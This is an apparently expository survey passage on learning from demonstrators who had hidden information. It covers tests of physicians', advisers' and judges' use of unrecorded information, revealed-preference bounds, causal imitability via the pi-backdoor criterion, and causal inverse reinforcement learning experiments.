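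The test pairs patients who match on the nine inputs to a standard risk score and swaps the decisions within each pair. If physicians had no extra information, a swap would be as likely to remove an error as to add one. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps added errors and 2 removed them (p < 0.001). The physicians evidently knew something useful, even though only 55% of their decisions were accurate by this standard, compared with 79% for a simple cutoff on the risk score. That cutoff would have missed 27% of the patients with bad outcomes, while the physicians missed about 1%. The extra information may still be in the hospital's files, since the test used only nine variables.

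The test by Alur and colleagues doesn't allow for decisions that change the outcome, although treatments are usually meant to change it. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) extend the test to actions and prove that records, actions and outcomes alone can't establish whether someone used hidden information well. An action may predict the outcome because it affects the outcome, because a hidden variable affects both, or for both reasons.

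They applied the extended test to academic advisers at Georgia State University, using data on 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five of 20 kinds of advice predicted later grades or enrolment beyond what the students' records at entry could explain. Three of these were associated with lower grades, perhaps because advisers gave that advice to students already in trouble. Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to stay enrolled, but students who plan to return may be more likely to ask for one. The test used only information from when students entered the university, so the advisers could also have been reacting to grades the university had recorded since then.

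A negative result can also be wrong. In the hospital, every patient gets the right treatment. If the right treatment always works, everyone recovers, and the choice of treatment doesn't predict recovery. The test would then find no sign of hidden information, although the doctors used it for every patient. A perfect demonstrator can thus make effects cancel, which Schechtman and colleagues call rare and assume doesn't happen.

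Asking the demonstrators is the most direct way to find out which variable is missing. Schechtman and colleagues read 1,594 comments that advisers had written about their meetings and found references to personal circumstances, career goals and money problems. In one example based on a real case, a student couldn't walk long distances, so the adviser found classes close together. The comments contain only what advisers chose to write down. Interviews can fill some of the gaps, especially if they take place soon after the decision and cover what the person looked at and what would have changed their mind. People may still give reasons they thought of afterwards, so their answers are worth checking against data.

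One way to check is to record more variables for a small sample. Suppose the hospital adds blood pressure to the records of 200 patients, 50 of whom have low pressure. If the doctors rely on blood pressure, all 50 will get A and the other 150 will get B. If the doctors are making random mistakes, about a quarter of each group will get A. A variable that doesn't separate the treatments can be ruled out as the main explanation, but the doctors may be using something else that nobody thought to record.

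### Reading a large or a small result

If z is large, a sensible next step is to find where the perturbations concentrate and ask the people who made those decisions what they knew. Benac and colleagues suggest collecting better data or treating later analyses with caution. But if the demonstrators were guessing, recording more variables won't help, and a model of random error would suit the data better.

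A small z is reassuring only if the policy also matches the actions well, because a heavy penalty can make z small whatever is missing. When the match is good, a small z may mean that the recorded variables already reveal the hidden one, as the traffic reveals the horn to a car with cameras on every side. But if one patient in a thousand needs A to survive, the average z could be close to zero even though that patient's survival depends on the missing variable. Researchers should look at the largest values of zₙ as well as the average.

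## What choices reveal when the demonstrator's information is unknown

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that choices alone aren't enough to infer preferences when people are unsure of the consequences, because different combinations of preferences and expectations can lead to the same choice.

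One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness, but a selfish proposer can also offer half. Suppose the sum is $100 and a selfish proposer believes that an offer of c dollars has a c% chance of acceptance. The proposer's average payoff is then (100 − c) × c/100 dollars, which is highest when c is 50. Manski works through six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations. Four of the six, including both selfish and fair-minded proposers, offer an even split.

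Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds that implausible, since ordinary people would have to solve inference problems that economists still argue about. He recommends asking people for their probabilities instead. Suppose the doctors in the hospital example recorded, before each decision, how likely they thought low blood pressure was. If they gave A whenever the figure was above 20% and B whenever it was below, A must be worth four times as much to them as B.

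Records of behaviour rarely include what the demonstrator knew. More recent work therefore leaves this information unspecified and looks for every set of preferences that could explain the choices, given something the demonstrator might have known.

### Allowing for any information

Gualdani and Sinha (2023), in *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, use one-player Bayes correlated equilibrium, a concept that builds on work by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. Under this concept, preferences fit the data if the demonstrator could have seen something that made every recorded choice the best available.

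Let s be the condition that matters for the choice, such as low or high blood pressure, and let u(c, s) be the value of choice c in that condition. The prior μ(s) gives how common each condition is, and f(c) is the recorded frequency of each choice. Preferences u fit if there is a table of non-negative numbers q(c, s), giving the share of cases with each combination of choice and condition, such that

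Σₛ q(c, s) × [u(c, s) − u(c′, s)] ≥ 0 for every choice c and alternative c′

Σ_c q(c, s) = μ(s) for every condition s

Σₛ q(c, s) = f(c) for every choice c

The first line means that switching all of the demonstrator's choices of c to c′ would not improve the result on average. The other two lines make the table agree with the prior and the record.

None of these lines includes what the demonstrator saw. If several signs each make A the best choice, A is also best on average across all the cases with any of those signs, so the first line holds. Conversely, any table that satisfies the three lines could come from a demonstrator who saw only a recommendation to choose A or B, issued with the probabilities in the table. Checking the table is therefore equivalent to checking every possible kind of information, and a computer can do it quickly because all the conditions are linear in q.

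The method still assumes that the demonstrator knows how common each condition is, interprets the signs correctly and never makes mistakes. It attributes all unexplained variation to the demonstrator's information, whereas the logit models discussed earlier attribute it to mistakes.

### The two treatments again

Suppose treatment A is worth a to a patient with low pressure, treatment B is worth b to a patient with high pressure, and the wrong treatment is worth nothing. Out of 1,000 patients, 250 got A and 750 got B.

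If the learner knows only these totals, every positive a and b fits, since the doctors may have recognised every patient with low pressure.

Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed Information*, study data of this kind, which show how often people made each choice but not under what conditions. They note that if the analyst is free to pick both the preferences and the prior, the exercise is trivial, because some combination will always make the demonstrator indifferent between the choices. They therefore take the preferences as given and work out which priors fit. With two conditions, the answer is a range. In the hospital, the share of patients with low pressure must lie between

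0.25 × b/(a + b) and 0.25 + 0.75 × b/(a + b).

The two treatments are equally good when the probability of low pressure is b/(a + b). The average probability must be at least that among patients on A and at most that among patients on B.

A learner who knows how many patients had low pressure can use the range in reverse to limit the stakes. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients had low pressure. Only 250 patients got A, so at least 150 patients with low pressure got B, along with at most 600 who had high pressure. B was the better choice for this group only if 600b ≥ 150a, so A is worth at most four times as much as B. If only 100 patients had low pressure, similar reasoning shows that A is worth at least 1.5 times as much as B. But if 250 patients had low pressure, as in the original example, the number puts no limit on the stakes.

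The learner can do better with measurements taken after the doctors have chosen. Suppose the hospital later finds that 60% of the patients on A and 13.3% of those on B had low pressure. Then the doctors were apparently relying on an imperfect sign of low pressure.

| | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Got A | 150 | 100 |
| Got B | 100 | 650 |

If the doctors had switched every patient on A to B, they would have lost 150a and gained 100b. Since they didn't, 150a ≥ 100b. Likewise, 650b ≥ 100a for the patients on B. The ratio a/b therefore lies between 100/150 and 650/100, or about 0.67 and 6.5. Equivalently, b/(a + b) lies between 0.133, the share of patients on B with low pressure, and 0.6, the share on A.

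The range gets wider as the doctors' information improves. Doctors who always knew the pressure would produce two zeros in the table, and any ratio would fit. Doctors who had no information about individual patients but still used both treatments would have to be indifferent between them, which would fix the ratio at 3.

Even the later measurements don't show which treatment a learner who can't see blood pressure should give to everyone. The answer still depends on whether a/b is above the cutoff of 3, which is inside the range. The cutoff would be inside the range whatever numbers the hospital found. It is the ratio of high-pressure to low-pressure patients in the whole table, and that ratio always lies between the ratios for the two rows.

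Comparing groups of patients can settle the question if the stakes are the same in each. Suppose the table above covers the day shift, and that at night 200 of the 400 patients on A had low pressure, as did 180 of the 600 on B. The night shift's choices imply a ratio between 1 and 420/180, or about 2.33. Since the ratio is therefore below 3, the learner can infer that giving everyone B is better than giving everyone A during the day. This inference relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the time of day may affect what the doctors believe but not how much the treatments are worth.

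The choices of two groups can also be inconsistent with each other. If two thirds of the night patients on B had had low pressure, B would have been the right choice only if a/b were at most 0.5, but the day shift's choices are optimal only if a/b is at least 0.67. No information could then make both shifts' choices optimal with the same stakes. Either the doctors misjudged the probabilities or the exclusion restriction is false.

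### What voters wanted in 2017

Gualdani and Sinha describe preferences with a formula that has a few unknown parameters. They check many possible parameter values to see whether a suitable table q exists for each. In a simulation, people choose one of two options or neither. The payoff from each option is β times a feature they can see, plus a taste they may be unsure of. The true β is 1.3.

When everyone knows their own tastes, a standard model that assumes this estimates the weight on the visible feature correctly, at 1.3. The estimate rises to 1.63 when one person in six has no information about their tastes beyond the prior, and to 15.2 when this is true of everyone. People who don't know their tastes choose by the visible feature alone, so the model greatly overstates how much the feature matters to them. The method that allows for any information gives ranges of 0 to 1.57, 0 to 1.71,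 and 0 to infinity in the same three cases. All three ranges contain the true value, but they also contain 0, because people who care nothing for the feature and know nothing about their tastes would be indifferent and might choose anything.

The main application uses survey data on how people in England voted in the UK's 2017 general election. In the model, a voter's payoff from a party depends on the distance between the voter's and the party's positions on four issues, each measured from 0 to 10, and on the voter's demographics and personal taste. Voters know the distances but may be unsure of their tastes, which could depend on less publicised policies or a candidate's qualities. A negative number in the table means voters dislike distance from a party on that issue.

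| Issue | Estimate if voters are fully informed | Range if they may have any information |
|---|---|---|
| EU integration | −0.077 | −0.384 to 0.083 |
| Tax and social care | −0.006 | −0.111 to 0.082 |
| Income inequality | −0.034 | −0.135 to 0 |
| Left–right position | −0.151 | −0.395 to 0.008 |

If voters were fully informed, three of the four issues affected their votes, and the fourth, tax and social care, had no clear effect. Without that assumption, the ranges of possible effects for all four issues include zero, although those for inequality and left–right position nearly or entirely exclude positive values. Allowing for sampling error widens the ranges further. Much of the apparent evidence that people voted on these issues therefore came from assuming that they were fully informed.

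Gualdani and Sinha also estimate what would happen if every voter became fully informed. Abstention would fall by 3.5 to 16 percentage points, Labour would lose 17 to 23 points, and the Greens, who had under 2% of the sample, would gain 15 to 18. The Green result is hard to believe. The model assumes that tastes for all five parties follow the same distribution and has no separate term for each party's popularity, so its voters spread out across the parties once they learn their tastes. Dropping the assumption about information leaves these assumptions in place, and they probably account for much of the predicted change.

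### Judges and the defendants they detained

In the hospital example, the learner eventually found out every patient's blood pressure. But the data often show whether a choice was right only when the demonstrator picked a particular option. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for such cases and applies it to New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The city asks judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Judges may learn something about this risk from meeting the defendant, but the data don't include those meetings.

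Let d be the cost of detaining someone who would have appeared and r the cost of releasing someone who doesn't, scaled so that d + r = 1. A judge should release a defendant whose risk of failing to appear is below d. For each group of defendants with the same recorded characteristics, this gives an inequality like the one for a/b:

failure rate of those released ≤ d ≤ failure rate of those detained, had the judge released them

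Nobody can observe the rate on the right. If it could be as high as 100%, the judge might have known exactly who would fail to appear, and any pattern of decisions would fit. Almost any pattern would also fit if d could vary with every recorded characteristic, because then no two groups would be comparable. The test therefore needs an upper limit on the failure rate of detained defendants and an exclusion restriction under which some groups share the same d.

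The limit comes from how the courts assign cases. Judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, so those at the same court around the same time should see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of a group, and 10% of those released fail to appear, which is 6% of the group. A lenient judge releases 90% of similar defendants, of whom 15% fail to appear, or 13.5% of the group. Even if the remaining 10% would all have failed to appear, the rate for the whole group would be only 23.5%. In the strict judge's group, 6 of those percentage points come from the defendants released, so at most 17.5 can come from the 40% detained. At most 44% of the detained defendants would therefore have failed to appear if released.

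Now suppose the strict judge also releases people from another group, and half of those released fail to appear. If d is the same for both groups, nothing the judge might have seen could justify these decisions, because the people released were riskier than the people detained. Rambachan calls this a misranking. The argument doesn't require the two judges to have the same priorities or the same information, as long as they see similar defendants.

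In a 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who made 243,118 decisions between 2008 and 2013. A statistical model predicted each defendant's risk from the outcomes of people other judges had released. Rambachan then looked for judges who released high-risk defendants while detaining lower-risk ones.

After a correction for testing many judges, 24% of judges failed if d was the same for every defendant or depended only on race. That fell to 20% if d could depend on race and age, and rose to 32% if it could depend on race and whether the charge was a felony. The published version concludes that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. These figures are minimums, because a judge who makes mistakes may still pass if hidden information could explain the same choices.

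For every judge who failed, the largest misranking involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. Where the data were informative, these judges appeared to underestimate the difference between the riskiest and safest defendants.

A judge could also fail the test because the exclusion restriction is wrong. For example, a judge might be more lenient towards parents of young children, even when they are less likely to appear in court. Rambachan got similar results after counting re-arrest as well as failure to appear, which makes it less likely that worry about crime explains the failures, but no such check can cover everything a judge might care about.

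Rambachan then estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. If it decided only the cases with very high or very low predicted risk, the worst-case outcome was never worse than under the judges and was up to 20% better, depending on the relative weight given to the two errors, but if it decided every case, the worst-case outcome could be up to 25% worse. Rambachan suggests that in the remaining cases the judges may have useful information that the algorithm lacks. A demonstrator can therefore make provable mistakes in some cases and still be worth deferring to in others.

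### From one decision to many

These results apply to each decision individually when each affects only its own outcome, as with separate patients or defendants. Doval and colleagues instead consider someone who makes several choices using the same information. Suppose the doctors also decide whether to keep each patient overnight, which is worthwhile if the chance of low pressure is above 10%, while A is worthwhile above 20%. Then the doctors should never give a patient A and send that patient home the same day. If the record contains such a patient, either the assumed stakes are wrong or the doctors didn't use the same information for both decisions.

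Sequences in which one decision affects the next are harder. Gualdani and Sinha's model is static, and Bergemann and Morris's result is also for static games, as Makris and Renou point out in their study of games with several stages. Doctors who treat the same patient repeatedly learn more as they go, and their treatments change the patient's condition. They may also choose a test or treatment mainly to learn from it, as the agent in Tiger does when it listens.

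The number of alternatives also grows quickly with the number of decisions. A single choice between two treatments has only one alternative to rule out. A doctor who decides every month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible schedules. The doctor can also make each decision depend on what has happened so far, which adds more possible plans. To test a reward fully, the learner would need to know how the patient would have fared under each plan.

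Some of the inequalities still hold. Whatever the doctors know at a given step, they could switch treatments and then follow a fixed schedule, ignoring anything they learn later. If they are choosing well, their actual course must do at least as well on average as that alternative. A learner that can predict the effects of such a schedule can therefore rule out any reward under which switching would have been better. Rewards that pass every such comparison may still be wrong, because the doctors could also have switched to a plan that used what they learned later.

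## Using a causal diagram to decide whether the demonstrator can be matched

Records of a demonstrator's choices often aren't enough to determine its rewards, even when the learner knows something about what the demonstrator could see. But a learner that only has to perform as well as the demonstrator may not need to know the rewards. It needs a policy that uses only its own observations and is guaranteed to earn as much reward as the demonstrator does. A causal diagram can often show whether such a policy exists.

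### Imitability

Zhang and colleagues call the demonstrator's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the recorded frequencies, a policy π for which

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every causal model that fits the diagram. Here y is the unrecorded reward and P(y) is its distribution when the demonstrator acts. The policy may use only recorded variables that the action doesn't affect. Because the equation has to hold in every model, an imitable problem comes with a guarantee. If a problem isn't imitable, the learner might fall short of the demonstrator, but it won't necessarily do so.

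Knowing that a policy matches the demonstrator is different from knowing the policy's expected reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the record omits the reward, nobody can identify a policy's expected reward from the record and the diagram. The learner may still be able to match the demonstrator, as with the driver who accelerates nine times in ten. Conversely, a learner that can calculate every policy's expected reward may find that no policy is good enough to match the demonstrator.

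### The π-backdoor criterion

Cloning is safe if the learner sees every direct cause of the action and no hidden factor links the action to anything else (the direct-parents theorem), but that condition isn't necessary. For a single decision, the π-backdoor criterion covers every case. To apply it, delete the arrows that leave the action, then look at the remaining paths between the action and the reward, following arrows in either direction. Two rules determine whether a path carries information:

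- Conditioning on b blocks a chain (a → b → c) or a common cause (a ← b → c).
- A common effect (a → b ← c) blocks the path unless the learner conditions on b or on something b affects, which opens it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner can match the demonstrator's performance exactly when some permitted set of inputs blocks every path. The learner then copies the demonstrator's probability of each action given those inputs.

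Take the driver who watches the tail light of the car in front while a drone records only speeds and positions. After the arrows out of the action are gone, some paths to the reward run through the recorded speeds and positions, and the learner can block these by conditioning on them. But the path

action ← tail light → reward

runs through a variable that isn't in the record. The learner can't block it, so the problem fails.

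If the light influences the driver but affects how well the drive goes only through the driver's action, the diagram has no arrow from the light to the reward. Speeds and positions then block the remaining back-door paths between action and reward, so the driver can be matched. The learner still won't know when the driver would have accelerated, but it can perform as well on average by accelerating as often as the driver does at each combination of speed and position.

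To see why, call the inputs z and the action x. If z blocks every path, then among cases with the same z, the demonstrator's choice carries no information about hidden causes of the reward. So P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z), and the clone's reward has the distribution

Σ P(y | x, z) P(x | z) P(z) = P(y),

where the sum runs over x and z.

### How an extra input can do harm

It might seem safest to give the learner every recorded variable. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of the highway example in which the record also shows when a car on the left brakes. That car responds to the tail light too, and the weather affects both its braking and the reward. Its braking is therefore a common effect, and conditioning on it opens the path

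action ← tail light → left car's braking ← weather → reward.

A learner that ignored the left car reproduced the distribution of the driver's rewards almost exactly, with a total absolute difference of 0.0018 between the two distributions. The difference was 0.2937 for a learner that used the left car as an input.

In a made-up example, the light is on half the time and the road is icy half the time, independently. The driver brakes exactly when the light is on. The left car brakes if the light is on or the road is icy. Braking earns 1 on a dry road and 0 on ice, while not braking earns 0 on a dry road and 1 on ice. The driver doesn't react to ice and so scores 0.5. A clone that brakes at random half the time also scores 0.5. In the record, the driver brakes in two thirds of the cases where the left car brakes and in none of the others. A clone that copies this pattern brakes more often on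 ice than on a dry road, and scores only 1/3.

With a single decision, the learner can check one set of inputs instead of searching through all possible sets. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that it is enough to check the set of all permitted inputs that directly or indirectly affect the action or the reward. The left car's braking affects neither, so the learner leaves it out.

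### Using the recorded numbers

A problem that fails the criterion may still be solvable once the learner looks at the actual frequencies. Consider a diagram in which the action x affects the reward only through a recorded variable w, while a hidden variable affects both x and the reward. If the reward is recorded too, the front-door formula gives the effect of each action:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

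In a numerical example from Zhang and colleagues, the demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time. The formula gives a success rate of 82% for always choosing action 0 and 18% for always choosing action 1, so the learner can match the demonstrator by always choosing 0. If it cloned the demonstrator, who chooses 0 in 82% of cases, it would succeed only about 70% of the time.

This works because the demonstrator's success rate lies between the success rates of the two actions. With other numbers, as in an earlier example with this diagram, the demonstrator can outperform every policy available to the learner.

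When the reward isn't recorded, the learner can sometimes use a surrogate instead, meaning a recorded variable that carries all of the action's effect on the reward. If the learner can find a policy that reproduces the surrogate's distribution, that policy also reproduces the reward's. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a task where images of handwritten digits represented one of the variables. Their policy's reward distribution differed from the demonstrator's by 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for ordinary cloning.

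Jamshidi and colleagues add information to the causal diagram about when an arrow is inactive. In their driving example, the record omits the speed limit, which affects both the driver's speed and the reward. In heavy traffic the driver can't go fast enough for the limit to matter, so the arrow from the limit to the driver's speed is inactive. A learner can therefore match the driver in heavy traffic but isn't guaranteed to do so on an open road.

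To match the driver everywhere, the learner must pass the π-backdoor criterion in every such context. This is also sufficient if no other variables affect the context variables, and the learner can then clone a separate policy for each context. The number of contexts can grow exponentially. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solves every case quickly is unlikely to exist.

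Contexts can also reveal the effect of an action on a surrogate. Suppose a company's prices depend partly on demand, except in a recession, and demand isn't recorded. The learner can then use the recession data to estimate how price affects sales. If sales are a surrogate for profit, the learner can look for a pricing policy that reproduces the usual distribution of sales. In a simulated extension of this example, the demonstrator averaged 1.367, the learner 1.358, and two simple clones about 1.19. The formula for the pricing example assumes that a recession affects sales only through prices, which would be implausible for a real company.

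### Several decisions

When the learner makes several decisions, its earlier and later actions also matter. Kumor and colleagues show that applying an ordinary backdoor check to each action in turn can then give the wrong answer.

In their example, two fair coins, each 0 or 1, are hidden from the learner. The demonstrator's first action copies coin 1. A display then shows 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the demonstrator's second action copies the display. The reward depends on three values, the two actions and coin 2. It is 1 if an even number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator always gets the reward. The learner has to take its first action without seeing coin 1, and the display alone doesn't reveal coin 2, so the learner averages 0.5 whatever it does.

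The ordinary check passes because, when it examines the first action, it deletes the arrows into the second, as if someone outside were going to set that action. But the learner will choose its second action by looking at the display, which depends on coin 1. Kumor and colleagues put this dependence into the diagram before checking the first action, and it exposes an open path:

first action ← coin 1 → display → second action → reward

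The learner applies the sequential π-backdoor criterion to each action, starting with the last. After choosing inputs for an action, the learner redraws the diagram with its own policy in place of the demonstrator's, then moves to the previous action. An action passes if its inputs block every path to the reward, or if the action no longer affects the reward once the learner's later actions are in place.

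In the second way of passing, a later action can make an earlier mistake harmless. To illustrate one of the paper's diagrams, suppose a doctor talks to a patient, enters a provisional diagnosis in the chart, and later chooses a treatment based on the chart. The conversation isn't recorded, but a lab result that arrives before the treatment reflects the same medical history and affects the outcome. The learner can't reproduce the diagnosis because it didn't hear the conversation. If it also based the treatment on the chart, it would be acting on its own guess. If it instead gives each treatment as often as doctors did for the same lab result, the wrong diagnosis does no harm, and the learner matches the doctor.

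The choice of inputs for the treatment therefore determines whether the diagnosis can pass. The chart alone would be a perfectly good input if the treatment were the only decision. Trying every combination of inputs would take exponentially long, so Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm that works backwards through the diagram and collects variables that can stop mattering. In the example:

1. The treatment could depend on the chart.
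2. The chart affects only the treatment, and the diagnosis could replace it as an input, so the chart can stop mattering.
3. The diagnosis affects only the chart, and the lab result could replace it, so the diagnosis can stop mattering too.

This leaves the lab result as the input for choosing the treatment. If the lab result arrived after the treatment, the algorithm would find no solution. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds suitable inputs whenever they exist. Kumor and colleagues prove that if none exist, no policy can guarantee matching the demonstrator.

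They generated 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In one diagram, where a later action can correct for an earlier one, the average gap between the demonstrator's reward and the learner's was 0.04% when the learner used the inputs they chose. The gap was 0.26% when the learner used everything it had seen, and 0.27% when it used only the recorded direct causes of each action. In a diagram that fails the criterion, the gap was only 0.19%. The theory concerns the worst model that fits a diagram, and random models probably produce much smaller gaps.

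### Doing better than the demonstrator

A clone that passes these tests earns the same reward as the demonstrator, even if the demonstrator is bad at the task. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to IRL, which can outperform the demonstrator when the learner knows something about the reward.

The first example is a driver who accelerates at random (x = 1 for accelerating, 0 otherwise). Traffic conditions z are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is 1 when x and z differ and 0 otherwise, so the driver earns 0.5 on average. The learner knows only that the reward has the form αx + βz − γxz, with 0 < α < γ. Accelerating adds α to the reward when z is 0 and α − γ, which is negative, when z is 1, so the learner accelerates only when z is 0 and earns 1.

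Now suppose z depends on a horn and on the wind, neither of which the drone records, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The driver hears the horn and accelerates exactly when it sounds. The reward depends on the action, z and the wind, so that the driver always earns 1. In the record, the average reward is therefore 1 for every combination of x and z. A constant reward fits this pattern, so a standard IRL learner that considers constant rewards finds no difference between policies and may choose any of them. As in the tail-light example, it expects to earn 1 but earns 0.5.

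No choice of inputs satisfies the criterion here. If the learner ignores z, the path action ← horn → z → reward is open. If it conditions on z, it opens action ← horn → z ← wind → reward. Causal IRL can't help either. Since z gives no information about whether the horn sounded, every policy based on z earns 0.5. The diagram is still useful because it shows that the learner shouldn't trust the forecast.

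Causal IRL helps when a good policy exists and standard IRL would miss it. Ruan and colleagues describe it as a game:

minimise over π, maximise over M: E_M[y] − E_M[y | do(π)]

M ranges over all causal models that fit the diagram, the data and whatever the learner knows about the reward. The learner is guaranteed to match the demonstrator if the worst-case gap is zero, and to do better if it is negative.

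Searching through all these models directly would be impractical. But with the right inputs, every policy's expected reward follows a single formula:

E[y | do(π)] = Σ E[y | x, z] ρ_π(x, z)

ρ_π(x, z) = Πᵢ P(zᵢ | earlier actions and inputs) πᵢ(xᵢ | zᵢ)

Here x lists the actions that affect the reward and z lists their inputs. The learner can compute ρ_π, an occupancy measure, from the record. It doesn't know E[y | x, z], so it treats this as an unknown function r, and the game becomes

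minimise over π, maximise over r: Σ r(x, z) [ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z)],

where ρ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This has the same form as ordinary IRL.

The formula holds if the inputs form a minimal set, which would fail the criterion if any input were removed. In one of Ruan and colleagues' diagrams, the demonstrator's first action doesn't depend on a recorded variable z₁, but z₁ and the reward share a hidden cause. A clone can safely use z₁ as an input because the demonstrator's action frequencies are the same for every value of z₁. IRL also tries policies that respond to z₁, which would link the action to the hidden cause of the reward. The recorded data don't determine what such policies would earn, so an IRL learner has to leave z₁ out.

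Existing IRL algorithms then need few changes beyond new inputs and a new occupancy measure. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner can use a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards features on which the learner falls short of the demonstrator and finds the best policy for the new weights, then mixes the resulting policies. For other rewards, Ruan and colleagues adapt Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions and inputs from the learner's, and trains the learner's policy to make the two indistinguishable.

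The approach also works for some diagrams in which no inputs satisfy the π-backdoor criterion, including the front-door diagram. It requires only that the learner could have identified the policies' expected rewards if the reward had been recorded. Otherwise, the learner may still be able to bound those expected rewards.

The table gives average rewards from four of the eight experiments, each repeated 100 times.

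| Experiment | Demonstrator | Cloning | Standard IRL | Causal cloning | Causal IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, reward a weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Front-door diagram | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Highway, with a hint about the reward | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Highway, without the hint | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The two highway experiments differ only in the hint, and without it causal IRL merely matches the demonstrator. It's unclear how the hint produced the gain. Ruan and colleagues say that it encourages the learner to drive faster, but their equation gives a higher reward for driving well below the speed of the car in front. The first experiment is easier to interpret. The reward is half the first action plus half a later result, and knowing that neither weight is negative is enough to see that the action and the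 result should both be as high as possible.

### Longer tasks

These experiments are small, apart from one simulation of continuous driving. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* applies the sequential criterion to simulated robots that walk through mazes for up to 2,000 steps. Computing the inputs for a task of that length took 4.1 hours. To avoid this, the paper solves a short version of the task and reuses the answer throughout, which takes a few seconds. The reused answer is correct if hidden influences last only a few steps and the causal structure is the same at every step.

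In the ant mazes, the imitator of a four-legged robot can't sense the orientation of the robot's torso, but it has a compass that the wind distorts. The compass reading is a common effect of orientation and wind, so the causal methods leave it out. In the humanoid mazes, tremors distort a vibration sensor in a similar way. The paper combines causal inputs with two newer algorithms, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the demonstrator's steps and 0 for the learner's own. IQ-Learn learns action values directly, and these imply a reward that would explain the demonstrations. The table shows how often each learner reached the goal.

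| Maze | Demonstrator | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using every sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 10.4% | 0% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Causal cloning does worse on the longer tasks because small errors take the robot into places the demonstrations don't cover. Causal GAIL has to reach the goal by exploring before it can learn much about the later part of the route.

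The zeros in the last column arise mostly because the hidden disturbances behave differently in the final test than in the demonstrations. Imitability, however, compares the demonstrator and the learner under the same conditions. During training, before the disturbances changed, the methods that used every sensor did about as well as the causal ones. When the researchers reduced the compass distortion to 15% of its usual strength, ordinary GAIL reached the goal of the medium ant maze 80.5% of the time, slightly more often than causal GAIL (76.6%).

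The causal methods don't have a guarantee here either, because the problem isn't strictly imitable when the orientation is hidden. They still succeed because the robot's position, joint angles and velocities contain enough information to navigate.

### Where the diagram comes from

One objection is that nobody has a reliable causal diagram for a busy road or a hospital. Kumor and colleagues reply that some prior knowledge is essential, since an agent can't draw conclusions about hidden variables from its observations alone. That seems right, but the knowledge is still hard to get. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* acknowledges that omitting an arrow from a hidden confounder to the action can lead to choosing the wrong inputs and learning a biased policy, and it describes learning the diagram from data as an open problem.

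Data can test parts of a diagram. Ruan and colleagues ran a causal discovery algorithm on real highway recordings and found that the speed of the car in front was independent of the following car's earlier accelerations, as their diagram implied. But in the tail-light example, whether the demonstrator can be matched depends on an arrow from the light to the reward, and neither is recorded. The same data fit the diagram with or without that arrow, so someone has to judge whether the light affects the reward.

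When in doubt, it's safer to include an arrow. Removing arrows never opens a path, so inputs that pass with all the doubtful arrows present will also pass if some of those arrows don't exist. But a diagram with too many arrows will often fail even when the learner could match the demonstrator.

### What this reveals about the reward

Knowing whether the criterion is met says very little about the reward. In the hospital with two treatments, the problem fails the criterion if the record omits blood pressure and meets it if the record includes blood pressure and nothing else is hidden. Even when the problem meets the criterion, the learner can match the doctors without finding out the value of each treatment.

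In causal IRL, the function r is the average reward for each combination of recorded actions and inputs. That average depends on what the demonstrator knew, so r isn't necessarily what the demonstrator wants. In the front-door experiment, the reward depends on the intermediate variable and a hidden one, but not directly on the action. Yet when the intermediate variable is 0, the average reward is 0.875 after action 0 and about 0.56 after action 1, because the action is evidence about the hidden variable. If a new demonstrator chose actions without regard to the hidden variable, both averages would be 0.75, even with the same reward function.

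## Removing noise that links successive actions with instrumental variables

Swamy and colleagues study disturbances that neither the demonstrator nor the learner observes. Suppose a pilot tries to fly a drone straight on a windy day and can't tell when a gust is coming. The record shows the drone's positions and turns but not the wind. A gust turns the drone off its intended heading, which changes its position at the next step. If the gust is still blowing then, it also shifts the next action. In the record, the drone therefore tends to turn left when it is on the left, and a clone may learn to turn further left whenever it is there.

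In their model, the recorded action is

aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁,

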